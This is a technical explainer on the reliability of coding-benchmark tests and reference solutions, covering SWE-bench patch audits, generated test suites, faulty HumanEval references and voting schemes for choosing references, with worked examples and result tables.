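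The uncertainty in the estimate is much larger than these discrepancies. Wang and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about nine points for a sample of 77, which gives a range of roughly 8% to 14% wrong patches when applied to the formula. A more efficient method could use the sample only to estimate how many of the other 215 flagged patches are wrong, since all 68 failures of the developers' tests are known. Of the 66 such patches in the sample, 11 were wrong, which suggests about 36 wrong patches among the 215. Adding the 68 gives 104, or 11.8%.

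Both calculations count every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the first formula would give 31%, and the scores would be inflated by 18 points. *Decided or Open?* (2026) argues that, on any leaderboard, counting every unrefuted patch as a solution gives the highest score consistent with the evidence. These three agents' official scores average 58.5%. After PatchDiff, the point estimates range from 52% to about 40%, depending on how the undecided patches are counted, and they would fall further if some of the 594 patches that passed both checks were wrong.

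The gap between two agents can change too. LearnByInteract led OpenHands by 7.2 points on the official tests, but its lead would shrink to 2.2 points if every flagged patch counted as a failure.

### Adding stronger tests to the benchmark

A benchmark can add the new tests permanently and rerun every agent's patches, instead of auditing patches one by one. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks and ran them on the gold patch and the agents' patches. When the results differed, two of the researchers reviewed the case. One task was to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library Seaborn handle missing data. The original test removed the x and y values from the same rows, but a new test removed only an x value. One agent's patch dropped missing values from x and y separately, so the new test left it with lists of different lengths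 and it raised an error.

UTBoost found 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified, and 92 of the 584 passing patches on those tasks were wrong. Adding SWE-bench Lite, a second, overlapping selection of tasks, brings the total to 36 tasks and 345 wrong patches. Some of the 345 had passed because of errors in SWE-bench's parser, which reads test results from a log, rather than because of weak tests. For example, the parser mistook a line of description for the name of a test. Correcting it exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified without adding any tests.

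The tests in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents, or 19.8%, while the UTBoost tests rejected 105. Under the SWE-ABS tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

#### How SWE-ABS writes its tests

GPT-5 first reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes additional tests for unusual cases. Because it has seen the gold patch, its tests may check details that a correct patch doesn't need to share. SWE-ABS therefore has a "decoupling" step, in which the model looks through its own tests for requirements such as exact error messages or unnecessary ordering and loosens them.

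An example from Astropy, an astronomy library, shows the value and limits of this step. The issue concerned a misleading error message about a table's columns. The model's first test required one exact sentence. The loosened test required only that the message contain "expected", "found", "first column" and the names of the two columns involved. Many more messages would pass this test, but a clear one such as "'time' must come before 'flux'" would still fail.

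SWE-ABS then finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the patched lines or depend on them, and requests tests for any of those lines that haven't run.

In the last stage, a model alters the gold patch to produce *mutants*, which are meant to behave wrongly but still pass the benchmark's tests. A majority vote of three model judgments determines whether each mutant behaves differently from the gold patch. If it does but passes the new tests, the model writes a test that the mutant fails. If the mutant is equivalent to the gold patch but fails the new tests, the model loosens them. On a sample of 100 mutants, the majority vote agreed with human labels 98% of the time.

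One mutant concerned a file format in which "NO" marks a missing value, regardless of capitalization. The gold patch converts each word to capitals before comparing. The mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it survived because the existing tests used only the first two spellings. As in the AtCoder audit, where Codex invented wrong programs to attack, a made-up candidate revealed a missing test case that real candidates might fail.

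The mutants contributed more than the search for untested lines. On 190 of the 500 tasks, at least one previously passing patch failed the initial tests. Testing the untested lines raised this count to 198, and using the mutants raised it to 251.

#### Do correct patches survive?

Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand. In 53 tasks, they found tests that still depended on details of the gold patch, and revised or removed those tests before calculating the main results. In one of these tasks, pytest (a testing tool) crashed when it displayed certain binary data. The gold patch displays the data safely and happens to cut it off at 42 characters. A new test limited the output to 42 characters, so it would have rejected a correct patch that used the display function's default limit of 240.

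Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. As Wu and colleagues note, this figure is the share of tasks with faulty tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Measuring the false rejection rate would require running the final tests on patches that people had independently judged correct, which the study didn't do.

The corrected tasks, where the model had written at least one unfair test, make up about a tenth of all tasks but account for 501 of the 2,184 rejected patches, or 23%. Excluding them leaves 1,683 rejections. If the manual corrections missed anything, it would matter most in these tasks.

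In a second manual check of 100 rejected patches, Yu and colleagues classified 47 as logic errors, 35 as incomplete fixes and the rest as smaller kinds of mistake. When they presented the work at a conference, they reported 46 logic errors and 29 incomplete fixes, which suggests that the categories are partly a matter of judgment. In both versions the errors add up to 100, with no category for correct patches. Either every patch in the sample was wrong, or the reviewers sorted errors without checking whether each rejection was fair.

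One of the paper's main examples raises this question. The task, from a Django issue, was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The gold patch converts the password to a string first. Twenty-five patches don't, and they fail a new test that uses a number as the password. Yu and colleagues count them as wrong. But their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, and a developer might reasonably consider a number in that setting the user's mistake. Wang and colleagues might have called these patches undecided.

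SWE-ABS has no undecided category, so its 19.8% includes an unknown number of undecided cases as well as clear faults. The figure falls within the 11% to 31% range that PatchDiff's results allow, although the two studies examined different agents. It is a plausible estimate of the share of passing patches that are wrong or questionable, but Yu and colleagues present all of these patches as wrong.

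The size of the drop also depends on which model writes the tests. On a random set of 50 tasks, GPT-5 and the open-weight model GLM-4.7 each exposed at least one bad patch in 31. The agents' scores fell by an average of 19.4 points with GPT-5's tests and 15.9 points with GLM-4.7's. SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks in several languages, but its tests are evidently no more thorough, since SWE-ABS lowered scores on a sample of its tasks by a similar average of 16.5 points.

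### Scoring tests on correct and incorrect patches

PatchDiff and SWE-ABS mostly do not measure the false rejection rate because they start from patches of unknown quality. Some earlier benchmarks for test writing check only that a test fails on the original code and passes with the gold patch. A test can do both and still reject every other correct solution. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment that used model-written tests to select patches. Of the patches that passed these tests, 47.8% were correct, but the tests rejected 80% of the correct patches.

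*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error using 82,579 patches by many coding agents for 619 tasks in ten programming languages. The official tests had accepted 27,749 of these patches and rejected 54,830, an average of 45 "correct" and 89 "incorrect" patches per task. An agent writes a test suite for the issue without a gold patch, as it would while repairing the code. The benchmark then runs the suite on the original code, the gold patch and every patch collected for that task.

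The last column of the table shows the share of tasks on which the suite failed on the original code, passed on the gold patch, accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one.

| Model | Fails before the gold patch, passes after | Exposure rate | Correct patches accepted | No mistakes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
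| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 49.6% | 84.7% | 61.7% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.0% | 82.5% | 49.4% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.9% | 80.5% | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.8% | 85.4% | 53.6% | 3.7% |

All eight models wrote tests that rejected most incorrect patches, but the same tests also rejected many correct ones. GPT-5.6-sol had the highest exposure rate, but its tests accepted only half of the correct patches. The false rejection rate is slightly lower than it appears in the table, because runs that crashed for technical reasons or timed out count as neither acceptances nor rejections.

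A failed test from GPT-5.6-sol is therefore weak evidence of a bug. Incorrect patches fail 88.6% of the time and correct ones up to 49.8%, so a failure multiplies the odds that a patch is wrong by about 1.8. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, exposed 74.1% of the incorrect patches and accepted 76.5% of the correct ones, which gives a factor of about 3. In the RGT experiment, where the expected outputs came from the human fix, the factor was about 30. The RGT patches were for smaller Java bugs, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a reference makes a failed test much stronger evidence.

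Someone with a gold patch could discard every suite that fails on it. This would help, but the remaining suites could still reject correct patches, because a test that passes on the gold patch may fail on a different correct solution. GPT-5.6-sol's suites met the gold-patch condition on 59.3% of tasks and accepted 50.2% of the correct patches across all tasks. Even if every accepted patch belonged to a task that met the condition, the suites for those tasks would have accepted at most 85% (50.2/59.3) of the correct patches on average and rejected at least 15%.

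The figures in the last column are low partly because each task has about 133 patches and a single mistake fails the task, as with SAGA's verifier accuracy. GPT-5.6-sol's lead over the two Claude models at the top of the table could be due to chance. Lu and colleagues removed tasks on which a panel of models consistently met the gold-patch condition, so results on ordinary issues would probably be better.

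Results varied widely between task sources. On tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.6-sol exposed 82.6% of incorrect patches and accepted 79.2% of correct ones. On DeepSWE, a set of long, original tasks, it exposed 96.8% of incorrect patches but accepted 34.3% of correct ones.

Training can improve both measures. Lu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on examples of test writing. When they chose examples whose test suites separated correct from incorrect patches, the trained model exposed 64.4% of incorrect patches and accepted 50.3% of correct ones. When they chose suites only for their behaviour on the original code and the gold patch, the rates were 59.0% and 44.0%. With twice as many examples chosen the first way, the model's own average score at solving issues on SWE-bench Verified also rose, from 67.5% to 71.8%.

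#### Whose mistake is it?

Some of these errors are hard to attribute to either the generated tests or the official ones. In one task, users of the web server Caddy couldn't set several default network addresses at once. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a suite that failed on the original code and passed on the gold patch. The suite didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a patch labelled incorrect. It also rejected a patch labelled correct, because it required an error when the list of addresses was empty, which the official tests don't. The issue specifies neither behaviour. The model was probably wrong to require the error, but the official tests may have been just as wrong to require a particular order.

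Lu and colleagues tried to limit such cases by having a model score the official tests for each task and reviewing the results by hand. This removed 270 of the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks, but only 25 of the 413 tasks from the other two sources. The labels still come from the official tests, which have the weaknesses that PatchDiff and SWE-ABS exposed. As with the contest datasets, a suite loses credit for rejecting a wrong patch that the official tests accepted, and here a single such rejection rules out a perfect result on the task.

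## When the reference is wrong, or is one right answer among several

A solution attack treats the reference program's output as the only right answer. This can go wrong when the reference is wrong or when there are several right answers. Both problems can occur in the small task of finding the longest word in a non-empty list.

```python
def misses_last(words):
    best = words[0]
    for i in range(1, len(words) - 1):
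        if len(words[i]) > len(best):
            best = words[i]
    return best

def keeps_first(words):
    best = words[0]
    for word in words:
        if len(word) > len(best):
            best = word
    return best
```

The function `misses_last` stops one word too early. On ["a", "to", "cat"] it returns "to", so as a reference it would reject every correct candidate. This fault is a *wrong output*, which a better program fixes without any change to the task statement.

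The function `keeps_first` has no bug. On ["cat", "dog"] it returns "cat", while a candidate with `>=` in place of `>` returns "dog". The task doesn't say which word to return in a tie, so this is an *open choice*. Only a better specification can settle it, because any reference has to return one word or the other. The task's author could require the first of the longest words or allow any of them. If any of them is allowed, a checker can accept both answers. EvoEval, a benchmark introduced in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (2024), normally compares a program's output with the reference's but has custom checkers for tasks of this kind.

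Most of the remedies below help only when the reference's output is wrong. Running ten more references on ["cat", "dog"] would show how many programmers keep the first word, but not what the task requires.

### Faulty solutions in HumanEval

HumanEval, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks in 2023, is a set of 164 short Python tasks, each with a reference written by a person and usually fewer than ten tests. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built EvalPlus, which added about 80 times as many tests and used reference programs to get the expected outputs. They needed references they could trust, so they rewrote all of them and compared the new programs with the old ones on generated inputs.

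They found defects in 18 of the 164 original references, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. Excluding the slow programs, which may still give right answers, 15 references (9%) gave wrong or missing answers.

One of the ten is supposed to check whether a date is valid. It rejects any date for which this condition is true:

```python
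month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition means "the month has 30 days and the day is below 1, or the day is above 30". The part after "or" applies to every month. For 12-31-1999, the condition is true because 31 is above 30, so the program rejects a valid date. Parentheses around `day < 1 or day > 30` would fix this check. The program's check for 31-day months needs the same correction.

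None of HumanEval's own tests exposed the mistake, so it did little harm while people graded programs with those tests alone. But it would cause correct programs to be rejected once someone used the reference to get the expected output for a new date, and a solution attack looks for such inputs.

Later benchmarks may have similar problems, but nobody has measured how often. In *Position*, Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025. Of these, 89.1% supply reference code, but 46% describe no quality check of their data, and only 1.2% are classed as checking it by running code. The survey relied on the benchmarks' papers, so some developers may have made checks they didn't report. It gives examples of wrong references but doesn't estimate how common they are.

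Another HumanEval program should return True only if a dictionary's keys are all lower-case or all upper-case strings, but its loop stops as soon as the second key has the same case as the first, so it returns True for the keys "a", "b" and "C". At least 15 later benchmarks draw on HumanEval, and any that copied its references without checking them may have copied the faults too.

### Audits of tests tied to a gold patch

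Open choices are a bigger problem in software repositories, where the developers' tests for a fix often depend on details of the gold patch that aren't in the issue. OpenAI has had engineers look for such tests in two benchmarks.

The audit of SWE-bench Verified appeared in February, in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They judged 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4%, to be seriously flawed:

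- In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation. One task asks pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to use type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a patch that solves the problem under another name fails before any test runs.
- In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description doesn't request. In one SymPy task, the developers had fixed three issues at once. The task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three.
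- Seven tasks (5.1%) had other flaws.

OpenAI's summary says that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. The body of the article makes a weaker claim, attributing the flaws to the tests, the descriptions or both. The narrow and wide tests, which clearly can reject correct work, account for 75 tasks, or 54.3%.

Both percentages apply only to tasks that o3 often failed. Choosing those tasks also selects for faulty tests, because a test that rejects correct patches makes a task hard to solve. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The true rate may be higher, because a model can pass an unfair test if its training data included the gold patch. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called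 `edit_only` that the issue doesn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of Django.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice after auditing its 731 public tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, its tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI reviewed only these more closely, in two ways. Agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which classified 200 as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken.

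These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 tasks, and OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Unlike the 59.4%, these percentages describe a whole benchmark, but they are calculated as if all 445 unflagged tasks were sound, so any flaw the filter missed would raise them.

Not all of the flaws would affect new tests that use the gold patch as a reference:

| Flaw in SWE-bench Pro | Effect | Would tests based on the gold patch have the same problem? |
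|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct patches fail over an unstated detail | Yes, if a new test depends on that detail |
| Underspecified description | Tests require behaviour that a solver couldn't infer | Yes, because the gold patch has that behaviour |
| Misleading description | A patch that follows the description fails | Yes, because the gold patch behaves differently |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete patches pass | No, and new tests could help |

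Low coverage was also the category where the two reviews differed most. The engineers chose it as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. A benchmark can therefore have some tests that are too strict and others that are too weak. Adding tests based on the gold patch could fix the second problem while making the first worse.

### Several references and a vote

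The simplest protection against a wrong reference output is to run several references and use their most common answer. In the AtCoder audit, a single reference would have missed 7.5% of the confirmed bugs, and three would have missed none.

How much a vote helps depends on whether the programs make their mistakes independently. Suppose three references are each wrong on 5% of inputs, and the vote fails whenever at least two are wrong. With independent mistakes, the vote fails on

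3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

of inputs. If the programs always fail together, it fails on 5%, and the extra references are useless. If half of each program's mistakes come from an error that all three share, the vote fails on 2.7%. Adding more programs with the same shared error would never bring this below 2.5%.

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one missile-defence specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each on a million tests. The programs were very reliable, averaging about 700 failures each. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed together on two of them.

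By these counts, if the tester had picked three of the programs at random and taken a majority vote, at least two would have failed together on about 37 tests per million, compared with about one if failures were independent. Voting would therefore have reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 19, rather than the several hundred expected under independence. A vote among all 27 programs would never have been wrong, because no more than eight failed on the same test, but few testers have 27 carefully written references.

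The experiment shows that we can't judge how far to trust a vote from the number of programs alone, though voting may still be useful. Eight references weren't enough for a reliable vote on the AtCoder problem that caused 123 of the 125 withdrawn flags.

A majority vote is also less likely to reveal errors when the output is yes or no, because any two programs that are wrong on the same input give the same answer. Two programs with unrelated bugs seldom print the same wrong ten-digit number, so their mistakes may leave no majority, which alerts the tester.

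Voting can also impose a requirement that isn't in the task. If seven of eight references return the first of the longest words, the vote will reject a candidate that returns the last, even though the task allows both. When references that have all passed careful tests disagree, it is a good idea to reread the task statement before counting votes.

### Do language models share mistakes?

A tester can have a model write ten references in a few minutes, but programs from one model may be much less independent than programs from ten people. When Xie and colleagues compared model-written programs with human references, the most common model output differed from the human reference in 15 cases and was wrong in all of them.

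Evidence from other kinds of task suggests that using several models only partly solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which is a reason to mix developers. It was also higher for more accurate models, so a tester who picks the best models available may get fewer errors, but a larger proportion of them may be shared between models.

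*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Errors by models from different companies can therefore be far from independent. The 0.77 figure doesn't apply to code, though, because forecasting is very different from programming and a surprising event can mislead every forecaster at once.

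Agreement among models can also reveal a wrong answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gave 37 models more than 12,000 exam questions, mostly with ten options. On 160 of the questions, every model's answer was marked wrong. If the models had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one on average. On one question all 37 chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six others 36 did. The paper concludes that the models agreed because the test was flawed. Likewise, if candidate programs from unrelated sources all give the same output and only the reference differs, the reference may well be wrong, though the candidates may all share the same misreading of the problem statement.

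### Slow programs on small inputs

A *brute-force* program tries every possibility instead of using a clever algorithm. For the largest-sum task, it can add up every run of neighbouring numbers and return the highest total. A list of 20 numbers has only 210 runs, so this takes almost no time. The program is easy to write and check, and it is unlikely to have the same bug as a fast solution because it uses a different algorithm.

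The tester runs both programs on thousands of small inputs. If their outputs differ, the input is usually small enough for a person to work out the correct answer. Xie and colleagues resolved most of the 15 differences they found between model-written and human-written programs this way.

But small inputs can't expose every fault. The numbers in the largest-sum task never exceed 1,000, so the sum of 20 of them is at most 20,000. A reference that stored the sum in a 16-bit integer, which holds values up to 32,767, would pass every test of that size. On a full-size list, the sum can reach 100 million, which would overflow the integer and produce a wrong answer.

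Models also make mistakes in brute-force programs. In the REFUTE experiments, incorrect brute-force solutions caused most of the false alarms in random search. A brute-force program can also repeat a misunderstanding of the task. If it wrongly allows an empty run, it will return 0 for [-3, -1, -2], just like the faulty largest-sum program.

### Estimating which references to trust

An ordinary vote gives every reference equal weight, even if some are more reliable than others. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates each reference's reliability from its pattern of agreement with the others. It uses Dawid and Skene's 1979 method for combining several people's judgments when nobody knows the right answers.

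In ExeCRE, a model writes ten brute-force references for a task. The system runs them on about 300 small random inputs and records whether each program agrees with the most common output. It then estimates, in turn, how likely the majority is to be right on each input and how each program behaves when the majority is right or wrong.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a coupon that is valid if an order has a subtotal of at least 25 and at least 3 items. Programs A, B and C are correct. D and E wrongly require a subtotal above 25, and F and G wrongly require more than 3 items.

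| Input | A, B, C | D, E | F, G | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtotal 25, 5 items | Valid | Invalid | Valid | Valid, 5 to 2 |
| Subtotal 40, 3 items | Valid | Valid | Invalid | Valid, 5 to 2 |
| Subtotal 25, 3 items | Valid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid, 4 to 3 |

On the last input, both bugs appear and the majority is wrong. We can score each program by the share of programs that agree with it, counting itself, averaged across the inputs. A, B and C each score (5 + 5 + 3)/21, or 62%, and the other four each score (5 + 2 + 4)/21, or 52%. The correct programs score higher, but none comes close to the 95% that ExeCRE requires before it uses a reference.

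The Dawid-Skene calculation separates them much more clearly. It can start with the vote shares as the chance that the majority is right, which are 71%, 71% and 57% for the three inputs. From these it estimates how often each program joins a right majority and how often it joins a wrong one, and it uses those rates to revise the first estimates. After one round they are 83%, 83% and 28%. With further rounds they approach 100%, 100% and 0%, so the method concludes that the majority was wrong on the last input. A program's score is then

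P(majority right) × P(program agrees when it is right) + P(majority wrong) × P(program disagrees when it is wrong).

For A, B and C, this is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 = 1. For each of the others it is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. ExeCRE would therefore choose one of the correct programs.

A small change to the example makes the buggy programs score higher than the correct ones. Suppose five programs are correct and only D and E have a bug. All seven agree on two inputs, and D and E are outvoted on a third. With the same formulas and starting point, the calculation again treats the majority as wrong on the third input, so D and E get a score of 1 and the five correct programs get 2/3. The method groups inputs by their pattern of agreement, and the pattern alone doesn't show which side is right.

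This kind of failure was fairly rare in the published experiments, though the formulas alone don't explain why. Dong and colleagues examined 233 cases with at least one right and one wrong reference. When all the wrong programs for a task behaved alike, ExeCRE adopted a wrong reference 10.2% of the time. When the wrong programs fell into several groups that behaved differently, the rate ranged from 3.1% to 14.3%. These figures leave out tasks where all ten references were wrong, since no method of choosing among them can help there.

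The main experiment used 182 contest problems. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the references, 86.5% of those ExeCRE adopted were correct, almost the same as the 87.2% for simple voting. But ExeCRE adopted 69% of the correct references, compared with 60% for voting. The quality of the model mattered far more than the choice between these methods. With GPT-5.2, 88.5% of the references ExeCRE adopted were correct, but with the small LLaMA-3.1-8B only 50.1% were.

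Dong and colleagues then used the adopted references to help models correct their own programs. TextGrad, an earlier method that relies on a model's judgment, gave GPT-5.2 unnecessary criticism of a correct program on about 113 of the 182 problems, while ExeCRE did so on 14. When no reference reaches the threshold, ExeCRE uses only the task's public tests, which probably explains part of the improvement. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of the problems with ExeCRE, 69.9% with TextGrad, and 62.7% with neither.

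The threshold lets some wrong references through by design. A program that is wrong on 2% of the inputs can still score about 98%, and a solution attack might find exactly those inputs. ExeCRE is also unlikely to detect an open choice if all ten programs come from one model that always makes the same choice.

### When there is no reference at all

Many programs have no trusted solution. The easiest alternative is to have a model write both the input and the expected output, but this can work very badly. In an experiment with ChatGPT, *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that only 6.3% of failed tests showed a real bug. In most of the other failed tests, the expected output was wrong.

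That work led to the published system TrickCatcher, which Kaibo Liu and colleagues designed for programs that pass their existing tests but may still have bugs. A model reads the task and the candidate, and repairs the candidate if it finds a problem. Repeating this gives several variants, and TrickCatcher discards any that fail the existing tests. The model also writes an input generator, and TrickCatcher runs the candidate and the remaining variants on the generated inputs.

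If any variant disagrees with the candidate, TrickCatcher uses that variant's output as the expected one. If several disagree in different ways, it uses the most common of their outputs. It does this instead of taking a majority vote because variants often inherit the candidate's bug.

In one task, a program must check whether three numbers are 5, 5 and 7 in some order. The faulty candidate checks only whether they add up to 17, so it prints YES for 5, 4 and 8. If three of ten variants fix this and seven keep the sum check, a majority vote would select the wrong answer, while TrickCatcher would use the answer from the three corrected variants.

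Liu and colleagues tested it with GPT-3.5 on 366 human-written and 151 model-written buggy programs. They compared it with a method based on majority voting, in which the model writes programs from the task statement alone. The table gives results for the 251 human-written programs in C++. "Precision" is the share of failed tests that show a real bug, and "recall" measures how many bugs the method finds.

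| Variants | TrickCatcher: precision | TrickCatcher: recall | Majority vote: precision | Majority vote: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.9% | 25.1% | 26.4% | 21.0% |
| 10 | 69.6% | 29.4% | 60.8% | 15.5% |

More voters made the majority method more precise, but it found fewer bugs. The two methods differ in other ways, so Liu and colleagues ran another comparison that changed only the voting rule. With ten variants written from the statement and filtered by the existing tests, trusting the dissenters gave a precision of 59% and a recall of 22%, while a majority vote gave 48% and 16%.

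All these candidates were wrong, which favours a rule that trusts any variant with a different output. On correct programs, adding variants makes false alarms more likely under this rule, because a single faulty variant can cause one. TrickCatcher averaged 2.6 false alarms per correct program with two variants and 5.0 with ten. Over the same range, wrong expected outputs from the majority method fell from 14.0 to 1.7. The majority method still produced more false alarms overall, but only because about 26 more came from invalid inputs, which a validator could remove. A majority vote with a good validator might therefore be better for a collection where most candidates are correct.

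A variant can help even if it has bugs of its own, because it only has to be right on the input being tested. Among the variants that gave the correct expected output for a bug-exposing test, 23.2% in the human-written set and 15.0% in the model-written set were wrong on some other input. Stronger models also improve the method. On the model-written programs, DeepSeek-V3 with five variants reached a precision of 91% and a recall of 44%, compared with 84% and 36% for GPT-3.5.

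### Asking people

When programs disagree and neither brute force nor a vote settles which is right, a person can read the task and decide. This works well for spotting a wrong output on a small input. For example, anyone who knows the calendar can see that 12-31-1999 is a valid date, even if the reference rejects it.

Reviewing tasks takes much more work for repository code. The SWE-bench Pro audit needed 1,430 reviews, five for each of the 286 flagged tasks. The engineers formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the gold patch before reading the automated analysis, so that it wouldn't influence them. OpenAI sent disagreements for further review. Even so, the engineers' judgments matched the agents' categories in only 74% of cases, partly because a task can be flawed in several ways. Seeing the gold patch early may also have made the choices in it seem more natural to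 the engineers than they were.

Adding reviewers doesn't help if the task doesn't specify the correct behaviour. The people who inspected PatchDiff's results left 51 of 77 cases undecided for this reason. A reviewer can report that an issue doesn't specify some behaviour, but only the project's developers can decide what it should be. Until they do, a tester can loosen the test, drop it, or report the difference without calling it a bug.

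EvalPlus improves the specifications of 83 of HumanEval's 164 tasks by adding preconditions, such as a line of code requiring a number to be positive. It uses them to reject invalid inputs, and a tester can also include them in the prompt to tell the model which inputs to expect. Preconditions define only which inputs are valid, so a task with several right outputs still needs a rule for ties or a checker that accepts all of them.
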